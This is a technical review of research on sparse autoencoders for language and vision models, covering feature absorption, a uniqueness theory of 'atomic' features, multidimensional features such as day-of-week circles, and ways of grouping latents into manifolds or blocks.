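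A deeper difficulty is that the derivation assumes which features are real. If the model has separate features for animal and dog, the diagonal latent is a distortion. But suppose the model has one feature for dogs, whose direction is $w_{\text{animal}} + w_{\text{dog}}$, and another for animals of no particular kind. The activations would be the same, and the diagonal latent would be correct. An SAE is trained only on activations, so its training cannot distinguish these cases. The experiment on "short" suggests the features are separate, since the model's answer depended on the S part of the latent and hardly at all on the rest. However, the prompt was a request for the first letter, which is when a model is most likely to use that part alone.

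## The view that clusters are mixtures that larger dictionaries resolve

Absorption can turn perpendicular features into similar latents, so the clusters may consist of mixtures of features. For example, latents for Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge may be close because each combines a direction for San Francisco with a direction of its own. On this view, the model's own features are further apart than the latents, and an SAE with enough latents, and enough of them active at once, should separate the mixtures into their parts.

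Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, suggested that mixtures might explain the many latents that Bricken and colleagues found for the word "the". The model might have one feature for the token "the" and others for contexts such as mathematics and physics, all nearly perpendicular to one another. A latent for "the" in mathematics and one for "the" in physics would then both include the direction for "the". Till doubted that a larger dictionary would help, because the SAE could spend the extra latents on more combinations. Peng and colleagues, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued instead that the true features, which they call atoms, emerge as the dictionary grows, with the most common ones first.

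### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

The theory postulates a stricter form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the activation for an input $x$ is

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ atoms, and $z(x)$ lists their strengths, which are never negative. At most $K$ of the strengths are above zero on any input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, showed that $M$ can be very large, because the number of features in a layer can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer must read each feature with a linear map.

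Two further conditions make the atoms identifiable. The first is that no small group of atoms is close to redundant. For any list $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries, $\|Av\|$ must be at least a fixed fraction of $\|v\|$, so no atom can be the sum of two others. The second, richness, is that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together in varying proportions. It would fail if "dog" were twice as strong as "park" whenever the two occurred together. Richness is an idealisation, because no real collection of text contains every possible set of atoms.

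Under these conditions, the atoms form the only efficient dictionary, according to the first theorem. Any non-redundant dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must allow at least $K$ active directions per input. If it has $M$ directions and allows only $K$ to be active, it is the same dictionary, possibly in a different order. If it has fewer than $M$ directions, it needs at least $2K$ active per input.

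The case $K=2$ shows why. Activations that contain "dog" and "park" spread over part of one plane, and those that contain "dog" and "rain" spread over part of another. A rival dictionary that uses two directions per input can cover only finitely many planes, so it must include both of these. These planes meet only along the "dog" direction, so the rival dictionary must contain that direction too.

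A related result shows how expensive it is to save on directions. For almost any choice of atoms in $d$ dimensions, an exact dictionary with $M'$ directions, fewer than $M$ but more than $d$, needs at least

$$K' \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-M'}{M}$$

active directions. In 3,072 dimensions, making the dictionary 10% smaller raises this minimum to 309, however small $K$ was.

### Which features a small dictionary recovers

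Nobody knows $M$ for a real model, and most SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has atoms. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active. For a dictionary of $m$ latents, let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over every atom outside the $m$ most common. The SAE recovers atom $i$ whenever

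$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

A latent recovers an atom if it has nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ depends on how close the match must be, but not on $m$ or $M$.

The proof starts from an SAE that keeps the $m$ most common atoms and drops the rest, which would have an error of at most $K\,T(m)$. A trained SAE whose loss is close to the best possible must therefore also have a small error, so it must represent any atom that is much more common than everything in the tail combined.

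This theorem does not need every set of atoms to occur, but its other conditions are demanding. Each input must have exactly $K$ active atoms, and the SAE must use at most $K$ latents. Whenever one atom is active, any other must be absent at least a fixed share of the time. The strengths must also spread over their whole range. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems, and they provide computer-checked proofs in Lean.

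The guarantee covers few atoms. If the atoms' frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the number it covers is proportional to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$, this number grows as the square root of $m$, so making the dictionary four times as large only doubles it. SAEs did much better than the guarantee in simulations with 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions and eight active per input. At $\alpha = 1.6$, when the SAEs were also allowed eight active latents, about 95% of the latents in each smaller dictionary had a counterpart with similar activations in every larger one. The share dropped when the SAEs were allowed far fewer than eight.

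### Recovery when one feature implies another

A hierarchy breaks the second theorem's conditions, because "dog" never occurs without "animal". The third theorem replaces those conditions with a family structure. Each family has one parent and two children, and whenever the family is active, the parent and exactly one child are active. Each child must be active at least a fixed share of the time. The condition for recovery is then $p_i \ge C\,T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor)$, where $p_i$ is the frequency of the parent and $T$ now sums over families. $m$ is divided by three because each family needs three latents.

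This theorem guarantees less than the second. It says that some latent will be active on nearly the same inputs as the parent, and likewise for each child, but it does not say that their decoder directions will match the atoms. To see why, let $a_i$ be the parent and $a_j$ a child. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_i\,a_i + z_j\,a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

Both sides equal the same activation. On the right, the parent has a different strength and the child has a different direction, but each is active on the same inputs as on the left. Reconstruction and the number of active latents are also unchanged, so the SAE's training objective does not favor the true directions.

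Because $\lambda$ is free to vary, a dictionary can recover a hierarchy perfectly, in the theorem's sense, and still have related latents that are not perpendicular. For example, suppose "pet", "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The two child directions become $a_{\text{cat}} - 0.5\,a_{\text{pet}}$ and $a_{\text{dog}} - 0.5\,a_{\text{pet}}$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with each other and −0.45 with the parent.

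With a negative $\lambda$, the same identity describes absorption, in which the child's latent gains some of the parent's direction. The theorem's assumption that a child can be stronger than its parent rules this out. If "pet" has strength 0.2 and "cat" has 0.9, setting $\lambda = -1$ would give the parent's latent a strength of −0.7, which an SAE cannot produce. In Chanin and colleagues' derivation, parent and child have the same strength, so the parent's latent never needs a negative strength. The two theories partly disagree about how strengths vary in a real model. Absorption is more likely where the child's strength rises and falls with the parent's.

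### Pet, cat and dog with one, two and three latents

Peng and colleagues use a small example to explain how a parent can disappear and then return. They use the term "molecule" for a learned direction that combines several atoms. In the example, half of the inputs are cats, with activation $a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{cat}}$, and half are dogs, with activation $a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{dog}}$. The three atoms are perpendicular.

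| Latents available | Learned directions | Strength on cat | Strength on dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Two | (pet + cat)/√2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| | (pet + dog)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Three | pet | 1 | 1 |
| | cat | 1 | 0 |
| | dog | 0 | 1 |

With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet". It fires on every input, so it looks like a latent for pets, but it reconstructs every cat and dog as a pet that is half cat and half dog. With two latents, reconstruction is perfect, but neither latent fires on all pets. Enlarging the dictionary from one latent to two would therefore look like "pet" splitting into "cat" and "dog". These two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so they form a cluster. With three latents, the "pet" latent returns and the cosine similarities between latents are zero.

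However, the example as it stands does not justify the step from two latents to three. Two latents already reconstruct both activations exactly with one active latent each, so a third only makes the code less sparse. The third becomes useful when the strengths vary. If "pet" and "cat" have independent strengths, uniform between 0 and 1, a single latent for both has an average squared error of about 0.08. Separate latents for the two atoms have no error, but both must be active. So the parent returns only if the SAE has enough active latents per input as well as enough latents in total. Peng and colleagues recognise this, and give too strict a limit on active latents as a second cause of splitting.

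### Latents that persist across sizes and training sets

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, whereas they would be replaced if latents kept splitting. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into one vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents, and raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

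The researchers paired latents one to one between dictionaries and counted a pair as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the 4,096-latent SAE's directions, 72.6% had a match in all five larger SAEs for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. When they matched latents by the correlation of their activations instead, also with a threshold of 0.7, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

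They also retrained three of the smaller SAEs for each model with 128 active latents:

| Latents in smaller SAE | Gemini, original | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, original | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

The match rate peaks at about 70% and falls to under half at 32,768 latents, even though those latents need to match only two larger dictionaries instead of five. Part of the shortfall comes from ordinary variation between training runs. Two Gemini SAEs of the same size that started from different random seeds shared 87.0% of their directions at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768. Enlarging the dictionary therefore loses few matches beyond those lost by changing the seed.

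The theory also predicts which latents should persist. At the three dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. The relation was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. Larger SAEs also kept a similar number of broad latents while adding narrow ones. In contrast, k-means, a standard clustering method, produced smaller clusters as their number grew. The comparison with k-means is less informative because each text belongs to exactly one cluster, so the average cluster has to shrink as more are added.

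A second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both. Across SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on five text collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it, between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and typically about 1%. Some of the collections overlap, which probably raises the upper end of the SAE range. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because when several of them explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into one another.

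An earlier version of the paper, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, predicted that different models share features. At 131,072 latents, about 11,000 pairs of Gemini and Nemotron latents had activations that correlated at 0.7 or higher, and 27,000 correlated at 0.5 or higher. These included latents for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and trigonometric half-angle identities. Such matches suggest that the latents are not quirks of one model, but they would also arise if the features came from regularities in text, since both SAEs learned from the same texts.

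### Known hierarchies and the letter "a"

Peng and colleagues tested the third prediction, that large SAEs recover parents as well as children, on three labelled hierarchies: the first one and two letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species from kingdom to genus. For each category, they chose the latent and activation threshold with the best F1 score on half of the data and measured F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries at every level of all three hierarchies.

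The geographical result is weaker evidence than the others. No SAE could reliably detect a city's continent from its name, so the researchers used the questions "what country is [city] in" and "what continent is [city] in" instead. Country and continent scores therefore come from different inputs, and a country latent and a continent latent could both score well without being active together.

Words that begin with "a" gave the clearest case of a parent disappearing and returning. These are the shares of words with each prefix that activated the best latent for "a":

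| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". The "ab" latent's direction was about 0.85 times the largest SAE's direction for "ab" plus 0.36 times its direction for "a", the kind of parent-child mixture expected from the pet example. At 131,072 latents, the broad latent for "a" was again active on nearly all of these words, and each narrower prefix also had its own latent. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale splitting, because the parent is missing only at intermediate sizes. Other letters showed the same U-shaped curve.

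But the SAE with 2,048 latents had 32 active per input, while the largest had 128. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, the U-shape disappeared. The loss of the parent may therefore have had more to do with the limit on active latents than with dictionary size, which agrees with the sparsity view. This explanation could also reconcile these results with those of Karvonen and colleagues, who found more absorption in larger dictionaries but less at higher L0. However, the same increase in active latents reduced the share of persistent directions in five of the six SAEs in the earlier table.

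Peng and colleagues also searched the largest Gemini SAE for hierarchies without using labels. They linked a parent feature to a child feature if the parent was active on at least 70% of the texts on which the child was active, allowing for sampling error, and at least five times as often on those texts as on texts in general. The child had to be active on at most half of the parent's texts. After they removed links that skipped a level, 114,762 parent-child pairs remained. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

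The comparison with texts in general guards against parents that are active on almost everything, a fault Cao and colleagues found in simpler searches. It does not guarantee a meaningful hierarchy. For example, one of the food latents is for the sentence on nutrition labels about a 2,000-calorie diet, which is more standard wording than a kind of food. The researchers chose to display chains that were easy to interpret, so we cannot tell from them how many of the 114,762 pairs make sense.

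### What the theory predicts about semantic clusters

In the Golden Gate Bridge neighbourhood, the smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, which would correspond to "pet" in the first row of the example. With a large enough dictionary and enough active latents, the region should have its own latent, and the directions for individual landmarks should become less similar.

The prediction is hard to distinguish from the map view by inspecting a single dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' explanation also gives similar features a shared part and private parts, with the same algebra. The two views differ on whether the shared part is a feature in its own right. If it is, its strength should vary separately from the strengths of the private parts, and an SAE with enough active latents can reconstruct the activations better by giving the shared part its own latent. If the shared and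 private parts always occur in fixed proportions, one latent per landmark is the right description, and the cluster should remain no matter how large the dictionary becomes.

Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on latents for "a" and the two-letter prefixes that start with it. Over 231 pairs, the median cosine similarity was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. Some pairs had negative values. The drop is large, but the larger SAE also had 128 active latents rather than 64, so the comparison does not isolate dictionary size. These latents also concern spelling, and nobody has shown that latents for related meanings, such as those in the neighbourhood around the bridge, become less similar in the same way.

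Other evidence makes mixing plausible. One Gemini latent in the 4,096-latent SAE fires on both mathematical transformations and questions about the Transformers films. The researchers rebuilt its direction from 17 directions in the largest SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.975 to the original. The main components were latents for the word "transform", the film franchise, change in general and electrical transformers. In the toy model from *Sparse but Wrong*, the mixing at low L0 grew with the correlation between features and vanished when the features were uncorrelated.

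The large SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had on average fewer than 300 active latents per token. Peng and colleagues predict that this is too few, because the sparsity penalty was too strong. If they are right, adding latents under the same penalty would not break up the clusters, but weakening the penalty might. Their experiments cannot confirm the prediction, because they trained their SAEs on embeddings of whole texts, while the SAEs behind the bridge neighbourhood were trained on a language model's residual stream. They suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

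### Whether more latents are enough

Peng and colleagues use the latents in their largest SAE, which has 131,072, as stand-ins for atoms, so each counts as a single atom by definition. When they describe a smaller SAE's latent as a mixture of "a" and "ab", those two directions come from the largest SAE. Its latents might be mixtures too, and a direction that persists up to that size could still split in a dictionary of a million. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of atomic features.

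Till's objection also remains open for SAEs trained in practice. If two common features often occur together in varying proportions, an SAE might use extra latents for several blends of the two before it represents a rarer third feature. A comment on Till's post points out that an SAE with unlimited latents could have one for every possible input and reconstruct each input with a single active latent, which would reveal nothing about the features.

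The theorems rule out this outcome by requiring that the learned dictionary, like the atoms, have no small group of directions in which one is a combination of the others. A dictionary with latents for "pet", for "cat" and for their sum violates this condition. Standard SAE training does not enforce it. Till proposed penalizing the cosine similarity between decoder directions. A reader reported a quick trial in which such a penalty only slightly worsened reconstruction, from a score of 0.846 to 0.828. The penalty would also push apart any features that really are close in the model.

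Extra latents may also be wasted if some features are not single directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models an SAE as a fixed number of latents divided among features. If every feature is a single direction, the best use of $N$ latents is one for each of the $N$ most common features, much as the recovery principle suggests. But a common feature that varies along a curve can keep taking up more latents, because dividing the curve into shorter stretches lowers the loss a little each time. In one simulation with a single such feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs behave this way. On toy curves where the feature's strength also varied, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss.

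Peng and colleagues reply that a curve in the activations does not rule out atoms. They embedded the 366 dates from January 1 to December 31 and kept only the activations of twelve latents related to months, discarding the decoder directions. A principal components plot of these activations still placed the dates along a curve, and eight latents for colours did the same for hues. Correlated activations can therefore produce a curve even when the directions contribute nothing. But they chose these latents by exploring the data, so the plots show that a few atoms can be enough to produce a curve, not that the model builds its curves from them.

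## The view that clusters are pieces of multidimensional features

A group of similar latents might also be a single feature that the SAE has split into pieces. The usual example is the day of the week, which a model could represent as a position in a plane, with the seven days around a circle. An SAE can only add up fixed directions, so it would need several latents to cover the circle, and someone reading them one at a time would see several concepts where the model has one variable. If this is right, a larger dictionary will divide the same curve into shorter stretches rather than separate the latents into simpler parts.

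### Finding circles in a dictionary

Two ordinary features also fill a plane, so *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) first defines when a feature is irreducibly multidimensional. The paper calls a feature reducible if some rotation of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would be independent if neither gave any information about the other. A code that gives each breed of dog its own axis has parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because the position on one axis always restricts the position on the other and few points lie at zero on either.

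Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations, and it is high when no rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line:

$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

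Here $f$ is the feature's value and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. With seven equally common dog breeds, six sevenths of the points lie at zero on each breed's axis, so the index is high. The index is lower for seven equally common days at the corners of a regular heptagon, because no such band contains more than two days.

Engels and colleagues expected an SAE to cover a circle with many latents. Two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Neighbouring latents on the circle should have similar decoder directions, so they grouped latents by cosine similarity. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined the principal components of each reconstruction.

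In an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, three of the 1,000 groups contained the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each on a circle in calendar order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. Combining the scores differently moved the months down to 105th, so the scores are a rough guide. The researchers also found days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model, but few other interpretable multidimensional features. They could not tell whether their method had missed some or there are not many.

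### Replacing one day with another

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave several models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too.

The researchers trained a linear probe to map the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle:

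$$\text{day } \alpha \;\mapsto\; \big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

They then moved this point to the position of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day. The plane therefore holds most of the information about the starting day that the model uses to answer.

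They repeated the experiment in Mistral with the plane they had found by clustering SAE latents at layer 8. They measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one. The SAE's plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the plane they had fitted to the task. At layer 6, the fitted plane from layer 8 had almost no effect, while the SAE's plane gave −2.32. This is unusually direct evidence that a cluster of latents can correspond to something the model uses as a whole.

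The experiment does not show that the model finds the answer by moving round the circle. Feucht and colleagues found that a later Llama model adds month numbers as ordinary integers, which suggests that the model may only read the starting point from the circle.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* extends the idea from a few circles to the whole activation. It models an activation as a sum of points, each on one of a large collection of manifolds:

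$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

$S$ is the small set of concepts present on the input, and $m_i$ is the position on the manifold for concept $i$. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this is the linear representation hypothesis. A curved manifold needs more dimensions than it has parameters. For example, a circle has one parameter, the angle, but needs two dimensions.

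An SAE could represent a manifold in three ways. In capture, a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold, and only their activation strengths change. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold and is seldom active with the others. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, the set changes gradually along the manifold, and many more latents are used than there are dimensions to cover. The paper calls both shattering and dilution "tiling."

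A circle of radius 1 centred on the origin shows why sparsity favours tiling. Because latent activations cannot be negative, the circle needs at least three latents, for instance 120 degrees apart. At a point on the circle midway between two of them, both activate with strength 1, for a sum of 2. With seven evenly spaced latents, the sum at such a point is only 1.11. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the L1 penalty is lower with seven.

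Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general version of this result. If a dictionary already has a perfect perpendicular basis for a multidimensional feature, along with a spare latent, rotating the spare latent to a direction between the basis directions lowers the loss, so training does not settle on the basis. They also showed that if only one latent can be active at a time, covering a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires a number of latents at least proportional to $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$. Halving the error therefore doubles this lower bound for a circle and quadruples it for an ordinary sphere.

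*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proves that an ideal encoder would still capture a manifold if $k$ latents span its $k$ dimensions and every pair of latents in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. For a plane ($k=2$), the limit is one third. Many public SAEs would fail this condition, since Lee and colleagues often found pairs with similarities above 0.5.

### Forty-eight synthetic manifolds

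The researchers tested these ideas on data with known manifolds. They used eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and made six versions of each. They placed the 48 manifolds at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space and formed each input by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active.

For each manifold, the researchers picked latents one at a time, always choosing the one whose direction explained the most remaining variance, until they had as many latents as the manifold has dimensions. They then measured how well these latents alone reconstructed the manifold's part of the input. Reconstruction was best in SAEs with about four active latents and worse in those with fewer or more. SAEs with few active latents shattered the manifolds, while those with many diluted them.

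The best value is surprisingly low. The shapes occupy 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them need about ten dimensions, yet an SAE with four active latents has only one latent per shape. The groups of latents were easiest to recover from their co-activation when about 8 to 16 latents were active. The benchmark supports the claim that the number of active latents changes how an SAE represents a curve, but it does not show which number is best.

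### Overlapping ranges in Llama

The same paper then examined layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained five types of SAE (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries) on 500 million tokens. Each SAE had about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and the main analysis used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The test concepts included colours, temperatures, ages, days and years.

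None of the SAE types achieved compact capture. Reconstruction of a concept kept improving as the researchers added latents well beyond the concept's number of dimensions, which is the sign of dilution. Individual latents covered limited ranges that overlapped. On the curve for years, some latents rose and fell around a particular decade, while others responded to the last digit and so activated every ten years. For the days, each latent responded mostly to one day, but the boundaries between latents depended on the type of SAE. TopK latents, for instance, divided the space by angle.

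*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a tidier case, in which a model tracks how many characters it has written on a line. The counts lie on a twisting curve in six dimensions. Ten latents, with two or three active at a time, cover the curve and closely reconstruct 150 counts. The reconstructed curve has slight kinks near each latent's direction. A person looking at one latent would see a detector for a range of line lengths and could easily miss that the ten together represent a single scale.

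### Steering from one value to the next

An SAE's features can tile a curve whether or not the model uses that curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tests whether the model uses it by steering, which means changing an activation and observing the output. For temperature, the researchers averaged the activations for sentences about similar temperatures, then moved in small steps from one average to the next. At each step they added the displacement to the activation of a fixed sentence and recorded the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. The paper reports similar results for other concepts, including colours and days.

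This is causal evidence that the arrangement of the activations matters, but it gives only limited support to the multidimensional view. The paper lists temperature and age as lines, and an ordinary one-dimensional feature would also produce a smooth change. Colours and days are better evidence. The researchers also moved the model's activations directly, without using latents, so the experiment does not show that any particular group of latents belongs together. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) goes further and reports that distances along a fitted activation curve match distances between the model's output distributions.

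For the days of the week, however, the smoothness depends on the layer at which one steers. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a closed curve through the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved along it at constant speed. Behaviour changed smoothly at layer 28, close to the output, but in steps at layer 2, where it changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Past work had found that models are less sensitive to small changes around naturally occurring activations. Here the sensitivity was lowest in seven regions, one for each day, which extended outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

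If the curve were a continuous scale of time, the points between Monday and Tuesday should represent times such as Monday night. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very late on Monday" move the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

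The gaps were also mostly empty in ordinary text. The researchers took web excerpts that ended in a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text shifted all seven activations together. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

The days therefore seem to be seven states arranged in a circle. An SAE with one latent for each day would divide the circle at the model's own boundaries, which is much better than cutting a continuous curve at arbitrary points. Days may be an unusually unfavourable example, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. They also note that part of the sensitivity pattern comes from the model's scores for the day names, and that low sensitivity may not always mean that an activation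 is natural.

### Couplings between latents

If an SAE has divided a manifold among many latents, one has to find out which belong together. Co-activation is an obvious clue, but latents can also be active together because their topics often meet or because one of them is nearly always on. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tries to separate these causes with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be +1 when latent $i$ is active and −1 when it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability, whose logarithm is

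$$\ln p(s) = \sum_i h_i\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i\,J_{ij}\,s_j - \ln Z$$

The constant $\ln Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two latents favour or exclude each other once the activity of all the others is known. It is zero if the two are independent under that condition. With only two latents, we can calculate the coupling from the four counts used earlier for phi:

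$$J = \tfrac14 \ln\frac{m_{11}\,m_{00}}{m_{10}\,m_{01}}$$

For the invented counts in the first section, the coupling is 1.34 between "animal" and "dog" and 0.24 between "cat" and "dog". It is exactly 0 between "dog" and the latent that is almost always on, although the conditional probability was 0.95. With more latents, the model can also discount indirect links. For example, latents for brackets and for code comments may be active together only because both accompany a latent for code, in which case the coupling between them is zero.

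In capture, all the latents in a group are active whenever the concept is present, so their couplings are positive. In shattering, the "Tuesday" latent is almost certainly inactive when the "Monday" latent is active, so their coupling is negative. In dilution, couplings are positive between latents that cover the same stretch and negative between latents that cover different stretches. The researchers therefore grouped latents by the size of the coupling and ignored its sign.

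A strong coupling is not enough to identify a manifold, as the value for "animal" and "dog" shows, so the researchers also check whether a group's activations vary mainly along a few principal components. Negative couplings are hard to estimate. If two latents are independent and each is active on 1 token in 1,000, they will be active together on average only once in a million tokens, so they can look mutually exclusive in a small sample.

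In a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one the researchers had not looked for, about the degree of measurement error in scientific writing. The researchers still describe this kind of grouping as unreliable, because many latents respond to several things. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tried similar methods on SAEs for vision models without much success.

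### Five ways to group latents

The same study compared Ising couplings with four other measures of similarity: decoder cosine, the conditional probability that one latent is active given that another is, the correlation between activation strengths, and pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more or less often two latents are active together than chance predicts. A good measure should give high values to pairs of latents within a concept and low values to pairs from different concepts. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the concepts most clearly. Decoder cosine and the correlation between activation strengths did not recover the concepts.

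If this holds in general, it is a problem for anyone who looks for features by clustering decoder directions. But the comparison used only three concepts (colours, days and temperature) with three latents each, so it covers nine pairs of latents within concepts and 27 between concepts. The choice of latents may also have biased the comparison against cosine similarity, because the paper's procedure picks each latent to explain variance that the previous ones left unexplained, which favours latents with different directions.

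This may be why Engels and colleagues could find the days of the week with cosine similarity when the later study could not. Suppose seven latents lie evenly around a circle, and half of each one's squared length lies along a direction they all share. Neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.81, and latents three steps apart have 0.05. A rule that links latents with a similarity above 0.5 still puts all seven in one group, because each links to the next. But three latents from different parts of the circle would look unrelated.

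### Dictionaries made of subspaces

One can train a dictionary whose units have several dimensions instead of grouping latents after training. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call this a block-sparse featurizer. Each unit, or block, has $b$ directions and produces a vector of $b$ numbers, which may be negative. In two of their three designs, the featurizer keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest vectors and sets the others to zero. The vector's length shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction within the block shows which value the concept has. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the method to robots, points out that selection must act on whole blocks. If the featurizer could select the numbers in a block separately, the block would break up into ordinary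 latents.

On synthetic sums of manifolds, the three designs recovered between 93% and 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The data matched the designs' assumptions, which gave them an advantage. The results for DINOv3, a vision model, are more informative. Fel and colleagues calculated how many bits each dictionary needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Specifying which units are active takes far fewer bits with blocks. Choosing 10 of 1,000 three-dimensional blocks takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 of 3,000 separate latents takes about 239. Blocks needed fewer bits overall, and the best size was two to four dimensions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

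In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, some well-known neurons each detect curves in a certain range of orientations, and SAE latents divide the orientations more finely. A single block covered the full 360 degrees. In SDXL, an image generator, moving within a block for pretzels changed the pretzel's appearance. However, Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language.

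Jerpelea and Ananthram independently tested one of the designs on 64 straight and 64 curved synthetic features. They also used two methods to group the latents of an ordinary SAE after training. The table shows the average share of each feature's variance that the best unit or group recovered.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
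| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

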